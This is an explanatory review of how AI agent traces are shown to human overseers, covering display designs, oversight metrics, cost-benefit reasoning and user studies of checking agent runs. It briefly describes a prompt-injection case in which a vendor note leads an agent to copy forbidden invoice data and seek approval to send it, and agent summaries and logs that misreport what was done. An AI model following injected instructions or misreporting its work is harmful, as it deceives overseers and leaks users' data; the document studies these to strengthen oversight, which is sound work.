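# Showing human overseers what an AI agent did and why: full traces, details on demand and the cost of understanding them

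## What an agent trace contains, who reads it and how it can be shown

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over many steps by operating other software. Nearly every current agent is built on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to generate more of it. A chatbot built on such a model answers a question and stops, while an agent built on the same model can search the web, run code, edit files, fill in forms and send messages. The agent uses the results of each action to choose the next one.

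Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, list four properties of AI agents and expect an agent to have at least some of them. The person and the software divide up who decides what, and when. The software acts on something outside the conversation, such as a website. It goes through several rounds of reasoning and acting. The person needs to supervise and correct the work as it happens, because software that can spend money or delete a file by itself can also do so by mistake. Such agents are now ordinary commercial products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones, with "autonomy & control" among its headings.

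An overseer is a person who must judge, approve, correct or stop an agent's work. This may be the customer who asked for the work, the developer who built the agent, or an auditor who reviews the work months later. Few overseers watch the agent from start to finish, so they decide based on a trace, which is the record of the agent's run that the system shows to a person. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, use the word for all the information that an agent system gives people about its progress: the plan, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. A complete trace is long and tedious to read, but a short one leaves out information. The time and mental effort a person needs to understand a trace well enough to decide is its comprehension cost, and much of display design is about lowering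 that cost without hiding the agent's mistakes.

### One run, from request to answer

In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test tasks, an agent has to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and plans to visit four times in a year. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser. A run on this task might go as follows.

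The trace opens with the request in the user's own words. The request leaves out which days the family would visit and whether they live in Washington State, both of which can affect the price. The trace then records the agent's plan (find the day prices, find the pass prices, multiply, subtract), which an overseer can later compare with what the agent did.

The agent then makes a tool call. A tool is any software the agent can operate, and a tool call is a short instruction in a fixed format, such as to open a web address, click a button or run code. The model generates the call and the surrounding software executes it. The trace records the tool's name and exact arguments, often with a sentence or two of reasoning about the call's purpose. It also records the result, in this case the ticket page, which the system may store as text, a screenshot or both.

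Suppose the page lists adult prices that change from day to day, and the agent finds no price for a five-year-old. It revises its plan by taking one day's adult price, estimating the child's price and assuming the family lives out of state, then moves on to the passes. All of this may add only a line or two to the trace, among the page loads and scrolling. The final answer is a single dollar figure with a short explanation, and the figure depends on the estimated child's price.

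Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, put the same cycle into notation. A trace T is an ordered sequence of n steps:

T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the observation (what the agent received, such as the content of the page or an error message from the previous action), rᵢ is the reasoning text, aᵢ is the action, and uᵢ is the address of the page on which the action took place. In the aquarium run, the guess is in one of the rᵢ. The underlying files are much less tidy than this notation. Zhang and colleagues had to convert logs from two agent frameworks, one of which stores a branching tree of operations with identifiers and start and end times, and the other a flat sequence of messages. So even "the full trace" is usually something a person has selected from a larger and messier log.

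Some parts of a trace are also more reliable than others. The surrounding software records tool calls and their results, so these records are about as reliable as that software. The model writes the reasoning text and summaries, which can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summary describing how the agent found a product that met every condition, when the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a qualifying option. A reader could discover this only from the recorded actions.

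A trace does not contain steps that the agent never took. If the agent never looks for resident prices, the trace has no line about them for an overseer to catch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that overseers need to know which sources the agent did not open and what information it searched for without finding, and that ordinary traces handle both badly.

### Four readers and their decisions

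A user who comes back to a finished task and checks the agent's work is doing what researchers call post-hoc review. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on one listings site and gets back "10 Ferris St". The user has to decide whether to contact the manager or to suspect that the agent missed a cheaper place or searched the wrong area. The user knows best what the request meant but hasn't seen any of the run.

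An approver, by contrast, judges an action that has not happened yet, often in the middle of other work. At an approval checkpoint, the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse an action. The interruption cost is the time the person takes to answer and to switch back, plus the errors they make on returning to the other task. The request may also look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Midway, malicious instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the tool, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the action is forbidden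 because the file contains the raw rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

Developers read traces to find faults in the agent and may not care about the particular answer. They do failure attribution, which means identifying which agent (agent-level) or which step (step-level) caused a failure, and they want detail that would distract a customer. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source interface for people who run many agents at once. It gives each run four views: a feed of reasoning, tool requests and responses; a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity; a debugging log with the number of tokens (units of text) used by each model call; and a console with the code and commands. If an agent has handed work to sub-agents, they appear beside it, and the developer can open their traces too.

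An auditor wants to know whether people actually supervised the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. It asks mostly for evidence about the approvers: how long they took, how often they edited or rejected proposals, whether the screen showed them the affected resources and the consequences, and how good their reviews were in a sample. It also proposes adding materially incorrect proposals to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, with the software blocking those actions before they take effect. An auditor therefore needs a record of what the approver saw and did, which a trace of the agent alone does not supply.

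*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a set of design principles from Meta, says an agent should expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions "at a depth suitable to inform oversight and to build trust". This is hard to disagree with, partly because the framework deliberately leaves the depth open and prescribes no interface. The depth that suits a developer will overwhelm a customer. Informing oversight and building trust are also separate aims, and a display can build trust without informing oversight.

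### Seven ways to show a run

Displays differ in how much of the trace they show (the disclosure level) and in how they arrange it.

The lowest disclosure level is the answer alone. For the aquarium task that is one dollar figure, which takes seconds to read and which the family can check only by doing the task again. A summary adds a paragraph, perhaps to the effect that the agent looked up ticket and pass prices and compared the cost of four visits. Every word of it could be true with the guess at the child's price still missing. Many products attach links to their sources as well. A link often helps less than one would hope, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it may open the page without the filters and sorting that the agent had set. (Their own prototype reopens the visited pages with those settings in place.)

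An always-visible trace shows every step on screen, including the estimate, the failed clicks, the reloads and the repeated searches, without the reader having to ask.

Progressive disclosure is a compromise in which the display first shows an overview and reveals detail when the reader asks for it. The family might see three headings, for the day prices, the pass prices and the calculation, and open whichever one looks doubtful. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), a prototype for supervising several agents at once, applies the idea to travel planning. It shows the top-level goals (flight, hotel, itinerary) and keeps the individual actions collapsed, on the assumption that people look at outcomes first and examine the process only when a result seems wrong. That is a reasonable description of what people do, but relying on it is a weakness, because a heading that reads "Calculate savings" gives readers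 no reason to open it, even if the calculation is wrong.

A checklist of requirements and assumptions leaves out the order of events. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' version, the requirements are conditions that one could write down before the run, such as two adults and four visits, and each gets a tick if the agent met it. The assumptions are choices that affect the result and are hard to foresee. For the aquarium, these would include the estimated child's price and the out-of-state address, and the family would see both without having to suspect anything. The checklist depends heavily on whoever compiles it. In their first trial, the researchers prepared the material by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as done, even if the agent had not done it.

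The most useful thing to show an approver may be a sentence or two on what the pending action would do, given everything that came before. In the invoice case, the ledger that Hossain and colleagues built shows the approver that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It leaves the approver to judge whether this is a violation, with the user's original restriction on the same screen.

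A multi-voice transcript is a chronological log in which several named speakers, such as a coordinating agent, sub-agents and tools, take turns. If one sub-agent books a flight and another books an evening show that starts before the plane lands, the reader has to connect two messages from different speakers, possibly many lines apart, to notice the conflict. In such a case, Zhou's prototype highlights the two conflicting goals and suggests repairs.

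Most of these displays differ in both content and organisation. A checklist, for example, leaves out steps and rearranges the rest, so if people do better with it, either change could be the reason. An evidence-matched comparison removes this ambiguity by putting the same facts in each display and varying only how they are organised. Hossain and colleagues compared their ledger with a chronological log containing the same authorisation, events and pending action.

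### What products put on the screen

Shome and colleagues describe the very different interfaces that two commercial agents had in 2025. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had three panes: past tasks on the left, the conversation in the centre, and a live view of the agent's computer on the right, with a dial for replaying earlier moments and a checklist of progress. The conversation included a detailed log of every action, with clickable links to search results and screen states. OpenAI's Operator had an ordinary chat thread. It showed a pulsing circle while it processed a request, then displayed the whole response at once, even if it ran over several screens. When the agent used a browser, a small preview appeared in the thread, and the user could enlarge it or take control of the browser. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT agent.

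Coding agents have moved towards progressive disclosure, and some users have objected. Version 2.1.20 of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, replaced the names of the files that the agent was reading with a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)", according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism*. In the online discussion that followed in February 2026, one developer wrote that watching the file names had often allowed an early interruption to supply missing context. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that a "verbose" mode now restores the full file paths, with further detail available through a keystroke. According to Anthropic's changelog from the spring of 2026, Claude Code now also hides the completion messages of certain background scripts unless the user opens the verbose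 or transcript mode. These designs assume a reader who can glance at a folded line and decide whether to open it, which a blind programmer using a screen reader cannot do.

Users of the leading commercial models generally cannot see the original reasoning text at any disclosure level. OpenAI's developer guide says the company provides summaries instead of its models' raw reasoning, and Vercel's *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*, updated in September 2026, also describes summaries for these models. The exception is gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Developers who run it get the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them on handling it and notes that the models on OpenAI's own servers "will not offer this feature for the time being".

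The programmer Armin Ronacher finds the same division across the industry. In *What Is Reasoning* (2026), he notes that open-weight models reveal their reasoning and that it can be long and confusing, which he thinks is probably a good reason to keep it apart from what users normally see. Claude Code goes further and by default hides the model's thinking from the screen. In another post, bcherny explained that it does this "since most people don't look at it", that skipping the summaries makes the program respond faster, and that users can switch them back on.

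Summaries can also come back empty. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that three models were returning empty summaries when developers requested the "concise" setting, though "auto" and "detailed" still worked. Text that does appear may be hard to read. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported in August that the loudest complaint among users of Claude Opus 5 was that they could not read its prose, and that Anthropic had added a "Concise" output style the same day.

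### How researchers measure whether a display works

Error detection means noticing that a result or a step is wrong. To measure it, researchers ask people to judge finished runs that the researchers already know to be correct or incorrect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the output was correct and allowed three replies, one of which was that there was not enough information to confirm it. Detection accuracy, the share of judgements that are right, can mislead. If nine runs in ten are correct, an overseer who accepts everything without reading scores 90 per cent, so researchers have to report accuracy on faulty runs separately from accuracy on correct ones.

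At approval checkpoints, the corresponding measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of rule-breaking agent requests that reviewers approve. A reviewer who refuses every request scores a perfect zero, so Hossain and colleagues pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that reviewers approve.

Comprehension questions test whether people understood the run, regardless of what they then decided. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 or 15 questions for each run, on what the agent did overall, how it spent its time, what files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong. They also gave participants guidance on where in the interface to look. Such a quiz usefully measures how easily people find information they have been told to look for, but it doesn't show whether they would notice, unprompted, that a price is a guess.

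Times from these studies are not directly comparable because the studies measured time differently. Zhao and colleagues timed each question, Hossain and colleagues timed each approval decision, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in one of their studies, counted the whole task, including time participants spent thinking aloud. Zhang and colleagues compared times only among correctly completed tasks, which keeps quick wrong answers from looking like efficiency.

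To measure effort as well as time, researchers mostly use the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate a task's workload under six headings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The "raw" version is the plain average of the six ratings, without the original procedure's weights. The questionnaire measures how demanding the task felt, so a person who checked very little can report a low workload.

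Confidence is how sure people say they are, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who claims 80 per cent certainty over many decisions and is right in 80 per cent of them is well calibrated. The Brier score is a common measure that takes calibration into account. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability of being right and x is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Good calibration alone does not show skill, because a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time and says "70 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the right decisions from the wrong ones.

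These measures can move in opposite directions, and speed and trust are the most likely to make a display look better than it is. In the family's aquarium question, suppose one pair of parents reads the summary for ten seconds and accepts the figure, while another pair reads the checklist for a minute and finds the estimated price. The summary scores better on time and very likely on workload, but the first pair has shown overreliance, accepting an agent's output when it is wrong.

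Trust has the same defect when it rises for both right and wrong answers. If an overseer accepts two results, one correct and one faulty, with 60 per cent confidence in each, the average Brier score is 0.26. A more polished display then raises the confidence to 90 per cent in both cases. The score improves from 0.16 to 0.01 on the correct result but worsens from 0.36 to 0.81 on the faulty one. The average rises to 0.41, even though the overseer is happier with the display and has made the same decisions.

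Time still matters. If checking the agent's answer takes longer than looking up the ticket prices by hand, the family would do better to look them up, but more likely they will stop checking.

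## Theory: when reading a trace is worth the effort

An overseer who receives an agent's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task by hand. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose among these options by weighing effort against benefit, mostly without noticing. Earlier experiments had found that people accept an AI system's wrong answers at least as often when the system explains them, and some researchers attributed this to fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that the explanations gave people no new reason to check the answers, because reading an explanation took about as much work as doing the task and so did not make checking easier.

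They tested this on 731 people in five studies, using mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which led out, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong the path ran through a wall. The highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to solve by eye.

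The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the same path out as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. Such directions are very close to a raw action log, because they list every step but the reader still has to trace each one on the maze. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

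Mazes suit this theory unusually well. A wrong path always crosses a wall, so the explanation always shows the error, and anyone can recognise it. When an agent never looks for resident prices, its trace shows no such sign of the mistake. The maze tasks also had tiny stakes, and their explanations were accurate by design.

### The sum, with invented numbers

For an agent's trace, the choice between accepting and checking comes down to one inequality. Let p be the chance that the result is wrong, d₀ the chance that the overseer notices a wrong result from the answer alone, and d₁ the chance that they notice it after reading the trace. L is the loss they avoid by noticing, t is the reading time in minutes and w is what a minute of their time is worth. An overseer who does not read expects to lose p(1 − d₀)L. One who reads expects to lose p(1 − d₁)L and also spends wt. Reading therefore pays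 when

p × (d₁ − d₀) × L > w × t

The three factors on the left multiply, so if any one of them is near zero, even a minute of reading is a waste. For example, a trace that reveals nothing about the likely errors isn't worth reading, however serious those errors are.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the overseer's time is worth $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, each step takes 12 seconds to read, and an undetected error costs $50. The overseer catches 20 per cent of wrong results from the answer alone. The short run has 10 steps and a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and reading it raises detection to 80 per cent. The long run has 200 steps and a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, but reading it raises detection to only 60 per cent, because one bad line among 200 is easier to miss. Doing the tasks by hand would take the overseer 15 minutes for the short one and three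 hours for the long one. The example also assumes, generously, that the overseer would make no mistakes when doing them by hand.

| Expected cost | Short run, 10 steps | Long run, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer unread | 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 = $4 | 0.3 × 0.8 × $50 = $12 |
| Read every step | $1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 = $2 | $20 + 0.3 × 0.4 × $50 = $26 |
| Do the task by hand | $7.50 | $90 |

The sensible overseer reads the short run and accepts the long one unread, even though the long one is three times as likely to be wrong. Reading all 200 steps would be worth it only if an error cost more than about $167. Suppose a better display lets the overseer check the long run in four minutes and catch half of the wrong results. The expected cost falls to $2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × $50 = $9.50, which is less than the cost of either accepting the run unread or reading every step. Reading all 200 steps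 would catch more errors, but a sensible overseer wouldn't do it at these costs, so in practice the overseer catches more errors with the shorter display than with the full trace.

The sum leaves out false alarms. A reader who meets a dozen failed clicks and retries may reject a perfectly good result and pay to have it done again, and long traces offer more chances to do that. L is also whatever the overseer personally stands to lose, and an employee who approves payments for a company may stand to lose nothing. The company's sum then favours reading while the employee's favours clicking "approve", and the maze bonuses suggest that people act on their own sum. (The choice of when an agent should stop and ask has a similar structure, with interruption cost on one side and accumulating errors on the other.)

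The hardest term to set is p, because the overseer has to guess it before reading the trace. After a long series of good runs, the guess will be low. If the display shows an overview first, the guess depends largely on the overview.

### Everything on screen, or an overview first

The strongest argument for an always-visible trace is that people open a folded section because something has made them suspicious, and when they can see only the overview, the suspicion has to come from there. Somebody chooses what the overview omits, and with agents this is often the model that did the work. A model that guessed a child's ticket price without detecting a problem may not mention the guess. A summary is therefore most likely to leave out the mistakes that the agent did not detect. Pattern Playground's *progressive disclosure*, an unsigned design guide, makes the related point about interfaces in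 general that people who never expand the first level take it for the whole answer.

If this is right, people who read full traces should catch more errors than people who read overviews on runs where the overview omits the fault. The gap should persist even when the missing detail is one click away, and the overview readers should be confident in their wrong judgments.

The strongest argument for progressive disclosure is that attention is limited and most steps don't affect the decision. Of 200 steps in a browser, perhaps five matter, and the rest are page loads, scrolling and searches that led nowhere. Someone facing all of them will skim, and so will still end up with a summary, but one whose omissions nobody chose and nobody can inspect afterwards. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent interfaces, reports that extra execution detail can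 make an agent's behaviour harder to understand. In one study it cites, developers found raw logs too verbose for diagnosing faults.

On this view, people who read an overview of a long run should do at least as well as people who read the full trace, with less time and effort, and their advantage should grow with the length of the run. They should also open the right section when the overview gives them some reason to.

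The two arguments hardly conflict on short runs, where reading everything takes little effort. On long runs, the disagreement is mostly about how often a serious error leaves a visible sign in the overview. An experiment will favour folding if it plants only errors that show in the overview, and will favour the full trace if it plants only errors that don't, provided that people read the trace.

As the blue path in the maze suggests, one way around the problem is to show readers the suspicious step before they ask. But the researchers' software had the positions of the walls to check against. For an agent, software can check some things, such as whether a search filter was still active when the agent read the results, but whoever writes the warning has to judge whether an estimated ticket price is good enough for the family.

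### From hidden controls to hidden explanations

Designers developed progressive disclosure for controls, decades before anyone applied it to explanations. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace it to the Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, and to early word processors. Designers originally hid advanced functions so that beginners would make fewer mistakes and learn more easily. One of Springer and Whittaker's sources is John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers's 1984 paper *Training Wheels in a User Interface*. In December 2006 the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen defined the pattern in his column Alertbox as moving advanced or rarely used features to a secondary screen. More recently Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, writes that four decades of evidence show that novices learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need one extra click. He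 argues that long-running agents need this layering even more than settings screens do.

He may be right about agents, but evidence about features isn't enough to show it. Someone who wants to print on both sides of the paper knows they want that and looks for the option, and someone who never opens the advanced print settings still gets an ordinary printout. But the family has no reason to look for the step where the agent guessed a price, and if they never open it, they get a wrong total.

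Springer and Whittaker applied the idea to explanations of algorithms. They built the E-meter, a web page on which people wrote about an emotional experience while a program rated how positive the writing was. The program gave each of 600 words a weight and combined the weights. On a scale of 0 to 100, its ratings were off by about 16 points on average. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating, which exposed nearly everything the program was doing.

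In the first study the researchers analysed data from 74 people, each of whom used both versions. Participants initially expected the word-by-word version to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 preferred each version, and participants trusted the two equally. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, although NASA-TLX scores showed no difference in workload. Some lost faith in the program when they saw its mistakes, and one could not overlook its marking "isolated", the most negative word in the text, as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge wrongly thought that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same word weights, but the gauge gave people less evidence of how crude the program was.

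The second study was a set of interviews with 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after pressing a button. Several wanted to see just the few words that mattered most. Others thought the program was wrong to treat "I" as slightly negative, though research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Four students saw a contradiction between a text full of green words and a negative reading on the gauge, because they assumed that every word counted equally. After some thought, one of them realised that a single strong word could outweigh several mild ones. Another hoped that pressing the button again would show more, and was disappointed to hear that it would not.

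From this the researchers proposed a layered explanation. The first press of the button would show a sentence on how the program works, the next would show the most influential words, and further presses would show the remaining words and then details of the data and the model. They did not test this design. They also suggested that people may benefit from simplified feedback that at first hides possible errors. That is reasonable for a low-stakes tool whose makers want to keep users while they learn how it works, but it does not suit an overseer, whose job is to find the errors.

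Later studies of layering measured different things. Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, concluded that the approach works, based on the opinions of prototypes given by participants in studies of 30 and 50 people. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people critiqued an AI system after reading about its training data. Detailed explanations did not consistently work better than summaries when shown all at once, but they benefited more than summaries from being shown in stages. People preferred the summaries but did not judge the system better with them.

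### Situation awareness

So far "understanding a trace" has meant noticing errors in it. Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex machines use a more detailed account called situation awareness, which they usually credit to a 1995 paper by the engineer Mica Endsley. It has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who only perceives the fuel reading is at the first level. One who also understands that it is low for the distance remaining is at the second, and one who then projects that the aircraft will not reach its destination is at the third.

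Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory based a model for supervising automated agents on these levels in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 of the display shows the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it projects. They define transparency as a quality of the interface that helps an operator comprehend the agent, so by their definition an agent that logs everything is still opaque if nobody can understand the log.

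A list of steps is enough for level 1, where the family needs to know that the agent opened the ticket page, found adult prices and entered a figure for the five-year-old. At level 2 they need to know that the figure is a guess and that the total depends on it. At level 3 they need to know that if the guess is too high, they may buy passes that cost more than day tickets. With only a list of steps, they have to work out the level 2 and level 3 information themselves from lines that may be far apart.

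Reasoning text only partly fills level 2. It usually gives the agent's reason for taking a step ("no child price listed, so estimate"), but the overseer wants to know how the step affects the answer. The invoice case has the same gap at an approval checkpoint, where an approver reading a log has to connect the copying of the raw rows with the later request to send the file.

In the inequality, a display that supplies levels 2 and 3 cuts reading time and raises detection, because the reader no longer has to make the connections. But someone else has made them, possibly the same model that made the guess, and a wrong connection may be harder to spot than a missing one.

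In simulations of military teams working with automated agents, the model's developers, Chen, Barnes and colleagues, found that operators performed better and trusted the agents more as the agents became more transparent. They were testing their own model, though, and higher trust is a benefit only if the agent deserves it. Independent evidence was thin for some years. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency.

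A later experiment, reported by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had the opposite result. In an online game, 180 people defended cities from missiles using one of six displays, two for each level. In sessions where people aimed for themselves with only the display to help, numbers that ranked the targets (level 1) raised the share of threatening missiles they hit by four percentage points over playing unaided. Lines showing where each missile was heading (level 2) raised it by three points, and lines showing the order in which the agent would aim (level 3) lowered it by nine.

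This is weak evidence about supervising an agent, since the agent was not aiming in those sessions and its plan mostly cluttered the display. It does show that a display can reach the highest level of the model and still take more attention than it is worth. Three new missiles appeared every four or five seconds, so the players had almost no time to read anything. A family checking an aquarium total can spare a few minutes, and they would probably most want to see the projected consequence.

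## Experiments on checking finished agent runs

Most people who gave an agent the family's aquarium question finished with the wrong total. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of how people check the work of the agent system Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Magentic-UI*. They designed it for people to work alongside because agents still perform worse than humans in most fields. Users can edit the plan before a run, take over the browser during it, and allow or refuse actions that the agent could not undo.

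### Guesses that people missed

The researchers first ran a formative study, watching people use the existing display to find out what needed fixing. Each participant ran three tasks at the same time, as a busy user might. The tasks were to answer the aquarium question, put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to an alphabetical file. The screen showed the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and a series of screenshots. Participants could step in or try again, so a wrong final result meant that neither they nor the agent had corrected the mistake.

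Among attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, the pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9, the recipe file in 5 of 10 and the aquarium saving in 10 of 12. These errors occurred even though the researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

Most of the aquarium mistakes were assumptions. In six attempts the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right total. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

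The trace was on screen throughout, but nine participants found the text, plans or screenshots verbose and repetitive. Eight looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only when something in it seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust the result anyway. That is sensible for someone who loses nothing if the total is wrong, which is one reason these results may not apply to people spending their own money.

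Closer reading would not have caught every error. The participant whose pizza order failed had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log reported three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe runs, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, so the trace contained no faulty step. Participants also disagreed about what counted as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough".

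The study tested only one display, so we can't tell how many of the ten wrong totals the trace caused. The aquarium question would be awkward with any display because of its missing dates.

### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues condensed the trace in three ways. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A "citation" display gave a short justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The "specification" display was the checklist of requirements and assumptions. The original trace stayed available beside each display. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the formative study, imagined returning to a finished task and having to judge the result.

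Each person judged three results with each display, two of them wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong results judged rightly | Correct results judged rightly | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

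The checklist did best, but by only six judgements over the flowchart, and each display had its own three tasks. One wrong answer in the checklist group was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt on sight. Few would doubt one of the wrong answers in the flowchart group, a link to the wrong files for the dog genome. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right answer for some tasks, including both with wrong results in the citation group but only one of the two in each of the other groups. The times include thinking aloud, so they are a poor guide to how long ordinary checking would take.

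People's explanations of their mistakes are more useful than the ranking. Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step. If an agent opens the right page but copies the wrong number from it, its flowchart still looks sensible. Four people were reassured simply because there was evidence to look at, such as a screenshot for every condition they could think of.

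The checklist avoided some of this but confused people. One participant said that its context was "very torn apart", and participants went back to the original trace eight times with the checklist, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This may be partly why they did better with the checklist. The researchers wonder whether its awkwardness made people think harder. Six participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Another participant valued the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other displays had suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

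Participants also ranked the three displays and the original trace from 1 (best) to 4. The original trace came last for general preference, with an average rank of 3.00, compared with 2.08 for the checklist. But when the researchers asked eight of the participants which would best help them check a result, the original trace came first, at 2.00, and the checklist second, at 2.25. These rankings fit the earlier calculation, in which a full trace can offer the best chance of catching an error and still take more time than the error is worth. They are only opinions, though, because the study did not measure how well anyone did with the original trace alone.

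### The checklist built into the trace

The controlled study made that comparison with 12 new people. Each judged eight finished runs, four with Magentic-UI's ordinary always-visible trace and four with an enhanced version. The enhanced version highlighted important text and parts of screenshots, summarised the agent's route, and listed its assumptions. It also marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it uncertain, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on an item took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Half of the results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a web browser. They then said whether the result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

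They were right in 35 of 48 judgements (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the enhanced one. The published averages are also enough to work out where the difference came from.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
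| Confidence after accepting a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people rejected when they had only the ordinary trace.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of the checklist on error detection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their comparisons as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. If the checklist really raised the share of errors caught from 54 to 75 per cent, which would matter a great deal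 in practice, a study would need about 80 wrong results per display, by the usual formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. This study had 24 per display, and the same few people judged them.

The finding that people caught errors faster is also uncertain. A saving of 41 seconds is useful, but the interval around the effect size (g = −0.65) runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no saving. Across all judgements, the average time fell only from 233 to 221 seconds.

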